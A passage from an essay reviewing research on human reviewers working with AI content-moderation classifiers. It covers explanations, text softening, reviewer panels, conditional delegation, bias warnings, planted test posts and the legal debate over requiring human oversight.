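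The platform could also make agreeing with the machine take as much effort as disagreeing, by requiring either one click or a short typed reason for both. When Beck and colleagues made only disagreeing harder, reviewers made fewer corrections, both good and bad, so equalizing the effort may change the mix of errors more than the total. One-click overrides would take almost no time, but five seconds of typing for every decision would add about two hours to a 1,500-item shift.

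### Explaining what a post implies

Reviewers who read hastily may miss an insult that contains no rude words, or remove a friendly post that contains several. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested short explanations meant to slow reviewers down. For a hateful post, the explanation names the targeted group and spells out the implied stereotype. For a harmless post that looks hateful, it might read "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

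The 454 participants, recruited online, each judged the same 30 posts by choosing one of four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it. Some saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, and others saw explanations written by two of the researchers. The table shows how often participants chose the right action.

| Posts | No help | Only the targeted group named | GPT-3.5's explanations | Researchers' explanations |
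|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful but look harmless | 44.1% | 45.9% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
| Harmless but look hateful | 56.0% | 57.7% | 53.9% | 63.7% |
| Easy | 85.4% | 81.5% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| All | 61.8% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 66.5% |

The researchers' explanations helped most with harmless posts that looked hateful, the ones creators are most likely to lose wrongly. GPT-3.5's explanations made no difference overall, but on those harmless posts people did slightly worse with them than with no help.

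Wrong explanations misled people. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5's explanation described it as a joke about two unrelated websites, and 40% of participants who saw that explanation flagged the post, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. Another post denied that a transgender woman is a woman. GPT-3.5's explanation identified the stereotype correctly, and 60% of participants who saw it flagged the post, compared with 40% of those who saw no explanation.

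GPT-3.5 was right about only 60% of the subtly hateful posts. GPT-4 reached 80%, and today's models would presumably do better. But better explanations would not prevent every mistake. Zhang and colleagues' explanations were always right, yet participants who saw them still misjudged 36% of the subtly hateful posts when the researchers reduced the four actions to "toxic" and "not toxic".

The median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15, which would add nearly two hours to a shift of 1,500 items. Naming only the targeted group took almost as long and didn't improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only for hard posts, but those may also be the posts the model explains worst. If a woman quotes a slur to complain about it and the explanation describes her post as an attack, the reviewer would have a reason to accept the wrong label.

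### Hiding the target and softening the words

Identity words and slurs can dominate a reviewer's first impression, and reading abuse all day is distressing. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce both problems with a tool that covers the name of the targeted group with a grey box and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. For example, Korea's "downfall" becomes its "embarrassing moment".

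In one study, four groups of 20 Korean speakers each moderated 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original text with the targets and offensive expressions marked. Another saw the comments with the target hidden, and a third saw them with softened wording. The last group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original.

| | Original text | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with originals on request |
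|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Harmless comments deleted | 4% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Park and colleagues don't report the third row, but it can be calculated from the others because half of the comments were hateful. The people who could reveal the originals deleted about three times as many harmless comments as those who saw the original text. With 20 people in each group, this difference may also be due to chance. But overall accuracy was the same in both groups, so wrongful removals are worth checking separately before adopting such a tool.

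HateBuffer didn't improve wellbeing either. Everyone felt worse and more tired after the task, and the groups didn't differ significantly. Yet 75% of those who saw softened wording said it had protected them. About 20 minutes of moderating may be too short to show a benefit that would build up over months.

People who saw altered comments also rated the hateful ones as less severe, at about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.9. On a platform with graduated penalties, these lower ratings could lead to milder action against abuse.

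HateBuffer hides the person or group a comment attacks, so it can't prevent a stereotype about the writer from affecting the decision. It also can't make up for vague rules, the problem Lee's reworded guidelines addressed.

### Sending disputed cases to several people

On most platforms, one person decides what happens to a post. In two earlier audits, moderators of large Reddit communities judged the same comments, and pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of them in one audit and 23% in the other. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a tool to find cases where moderators would disagree and send them to a panel.

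Venire learns from a community's records how each moderator tends to decide, then predicts how everyone on the team would judge a new post. In simulations, one person judged each post. If a post was chosen for a panel, a second person also judged it, and a third broke any tie. Koshy and colleagues compared ways of choosing posts for panels and counted how often the final decision matched the majority view of everyone who had rated the post.

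Choosing the posts with the highest predicted disagreement hardly helped. It worked best to choose posts where the first reviewer's decision differed from the predicted majority decision. A calculation that assumes panel members decide independently shows why.

| Share of the team holding the majority view | One person decides with the majority | Panel of three decides with the majority | Panel reverses a first decision that went against the majority |
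|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 81% |

When the team is split 60 to 40, extra opinions are almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. A panel helps much more when a large majority of the team agrees and the first reviewer happens to disagree.

On a large collection of comments rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of comments to panels with the best method gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, 34 online workers applied a real Reddit community's rule against rudeness, and about 60% of comments had to go to panels. Each panel needs one or two extra opinions, so the workload would rise by 30 to 60% in the first case and 60 to 120% in the second.

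Six Reddit moderators then tried the tool on real comments. Five said the predictions influenced whether they called a panel, and three said the predictions didn't sway their own verdicts. But one said that when unsure about a comment, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". In earlier interviews, moderators had worried about workload and delay, and one said that a post no longer matters if the decision takes three days.

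Panels make decisions more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If nine in ten moderators would misread a community's slang and remove a harmless post, a panel of three will remove it 97% of the time. Venire's best method could make this worse. When a moderator who understands the slang keeps the post up, that decision disagrees with the predicted majority, so the tool recommends a panel, which then has an 81% chance of overruling the correct decision. A panel for such posts would need members who know the community.

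#### Meta's second opinions

In January 2025, Meta said it would more often require several reviewers to agree before taking a post down, and that it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts. It doesn't appear to have published a separate test of either change. Its later error rates also reflect other changes it made that year, such as relying more on user reports for less severe violations.

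Requiring two reviewers to agree before a post is removed should reduce wrongful removals but let more violations through. Suppose each reviewer removes 30% of harmless posts and 80% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree to remove 9% of the harmless posts and 64% of the violations. But reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same posts. In the earlier example of appeals, a second reviewer repeated 70% of the first one's mistakes. At that rate, two reviewers will still remove 21% of the harmless posts.

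A language model is faster and cheaper than a second reviewer, and its mistakes may differ from a person's. But Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions, so they may misjudge many of the same posts that reviewers do. Whether a second opinion protects a group depends on how often the model catches the first reviewer's mistakes on that group's posts. An average across all posts won't show that rate.

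### Deciding in advance when to trust the model

A reviewer normally has to judge the machine's reliability again with every post. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people make this judgment once, beforehand. They searched a collection of comments for a word, looked at how well the model handled the comments containing it, and decided whether to trust the model on that word. Afterward, the model could act only on comments that contained a trusted word and that it predicted to be toxic.

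The 240 participants, also recruited online, each had to choose at least ten words. The comparison group wrote simple keyword rules, like those many Reddit moderators already use, that reported every comment containing a chosen word. One part of the test used Wikipedia comments like those the model had learned from, and the other used unfamiliar Reddit comments. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

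Adding people's rules made the model more precise on both sites. The combination also beat the simple keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was much weaker. On Reddit, people who also saw a list of the words the model relied on most did worse than those who wrote simple keyword rules. Many followed the list and picked words that were also common in harmless comments.

Some of the good rules weren't about swearing. On Wikipedia, "you" worked well because the model could usually distinguish a personal attack from an ordinary remark, which a simple keyword rule can't do.

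Many participants chose slurs, which could cause trouble for creators who reclaim or discuss them. In one Reddit comment that the model wrongly predicted to be toxic, a Pakistani user complained about being banned for using a word for Pakistanis that the user didn't consider offensive. A rule that trusts the model on that word would report the complaint. Lai and colleagues didn't compare results by creator group. A platform could instead write a rule that never lets the model act alone on a word that some community has reclaimed, but the experiment didn't test this.

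This method takes little of reviewers' time during a shift. The work is in writing the rules and revising them when the slang or the model changes.

### Warning people about biased advice

Reviewers might correct for a classifier's bias if they knew about it. The closest test of this idea comes from outside content moderation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. Each participant worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how biased the AI was and which features caused the bias, in an order that varied between participants.

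For each participant, the researchers measured how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. These gaps shrank with each kind of help.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
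| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

The last row is a separate calculation that undermines the result. With eight decisions, a participant judged only four Black and four white candidates. Somebody who is right 60% of the time about both groups will often, by luck, get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. The average gap from luck alone is about 27 points with eight decisions and shrinks as people make more decisions. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the experiment ruled out this problem, but the reported gaps closely match those expected from chance and are no larger.

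They also report that the share of parole denials that were right rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% is odd. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time overall must be right in more than half of all their denials combined. The average probably fell below half because some participants denied parole very rarely, which is more likely with only eight decisions.

Participants followed the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and found the system harder to use with the chart. The experiment couldn't show whether people can spot biased advice, because the recommendations were equally good for every group and the charts were random. A fairer test would use biased advice and give everyone the same number of cases. In moderation, the warning could be a single sentence, such as "The classifier scores posts in African American English too high."

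### Planted posts, scored by group

A platform can test any of these changes by planting posts with known right answers in the review queue. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a proposal for "reliance drills", which monitor how far people depend on an AI. In a review queue, the platform would deliberately give some of the planted posts a wrong machine label.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses a scoring scheme that would suit such a test. It measures how often people follow the AI's wrong advice (undercorrection) and how often they override its right advice (overcorrection). The platform would calculate both rates for each group of creators, and separately for "remove" and "fine" labels, because different patterns suggest different remedies.

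| What happens to a group's harmless posts | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept more wrong "remove" labels, but seldom override "fine" ones | They defer to the machine more for this group | Decide before seeing the label |
| Reviewers remove more posts whichever label they see | They misread or distrust the group's posts | Reviewers who know the community, or a clearer rule |
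| No difference from other groups | The gap arises outside review | Check the classifier and appeals |

To separate misreading from distrust, the platform could show different reviewers the same post under different names and photographs, as Feezell and colleagues did with survey participants.

A test of this kind can be small. If reviewers accept 20% of wrong labels for one group and 30% for another, about 300 planted decisions per group would reveal the gap four times out of five. Thirty reviewers who each saw ten planted posts from each group would provide that in one shift, and it would take about an hour and a half of review time in total. The posts should differ between reviewers, because results from the same ten posts might reflect the oddities of those ten.

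Panels that include people who know each community would have to agree beforehand on the right answers for the planted posts, which will exclude some of the hardest posts. The platform should plant copies, so that a mistake in the test doesn't remove anyone's real post. It should tell reviewers that planted posts exist, because that is fair to them and because finding out halfway through would damage their trust in every label. If the planted posts look different from ordinary ones, reviewers will take more care with them and the results will overstate how well they usually do.

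### Whether the law should require a person

EU law requires human involvement in some moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise complaints, and the Copyright Directive gives users human review when they dispute the removal of an upload. The regulation on terrorist content calls for human oversight and verification when platforms use automated measures. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score might count as the decision if a reviewer always accepts it.

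Supporters of these duties can point to cases where people caught software errors. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed danger that faulty scores did not reflect, and on appeal Meta restored 210 of 215 copies of a cartoon that its software had wrongly removed. People can also consider facts that nobody anticipated when training the model, and those affected can ask a named person to explain a decision. Without a legal duty, a company has a financial reason to drop human review even where it works.

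The law scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the algorithm or asking whether to use it at all. If something goes wrong, the overseer can take the blame.

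Green's argument about governments also applies to platforms. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's comment that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A reviewer who confirms a label in a few seconds gives the creator little protection, but allows the platform to say truthfully that a person made the decision.

Green's remedy is to demand evidence first. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show that its proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would have a say before the agency could go ahead. For a platform, the minimum standard could be that review corrects more decisions than it spoils:

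RE × (1 − U) > (1 − RE) × O

Here RE is the share of reviewed labels that are wrong, U is undercorrection and O is overcorrection. A team that accepts 30% of wrong labels and overrides 15% of right ones meets this standard only if more than about 18% of the labels the team reviews are wrong. A platform would also have to meet it for each group separately, since a gain for most creators can outweigh a loss for a few in the overall result.

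One objection is that human review serves purposes other than accuracy. Someone who has lost an account may want a person to hear their side even if a machine would be right more often. This is a reasonable argument for a right to a human appeal, but lawmakers who accept it shouldn't assume that the appeal also prevents mistakes.

An evidence requirement could also become an excuse for removing human reviewers. Meta says its AI systems already make fewer mistakes than reviewers do, and a platform that understaffed its review teams could use their poor results to argue for abolishing them. The rule would therefore have to specify what happens after a failed test. Green says governments should not use the algorithm in that case, but a platform with billions of posts can hardly do without one. A regulator could instead require the platform to give reviewers more time and repeat the test, using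 planted posts that the regulator chose.
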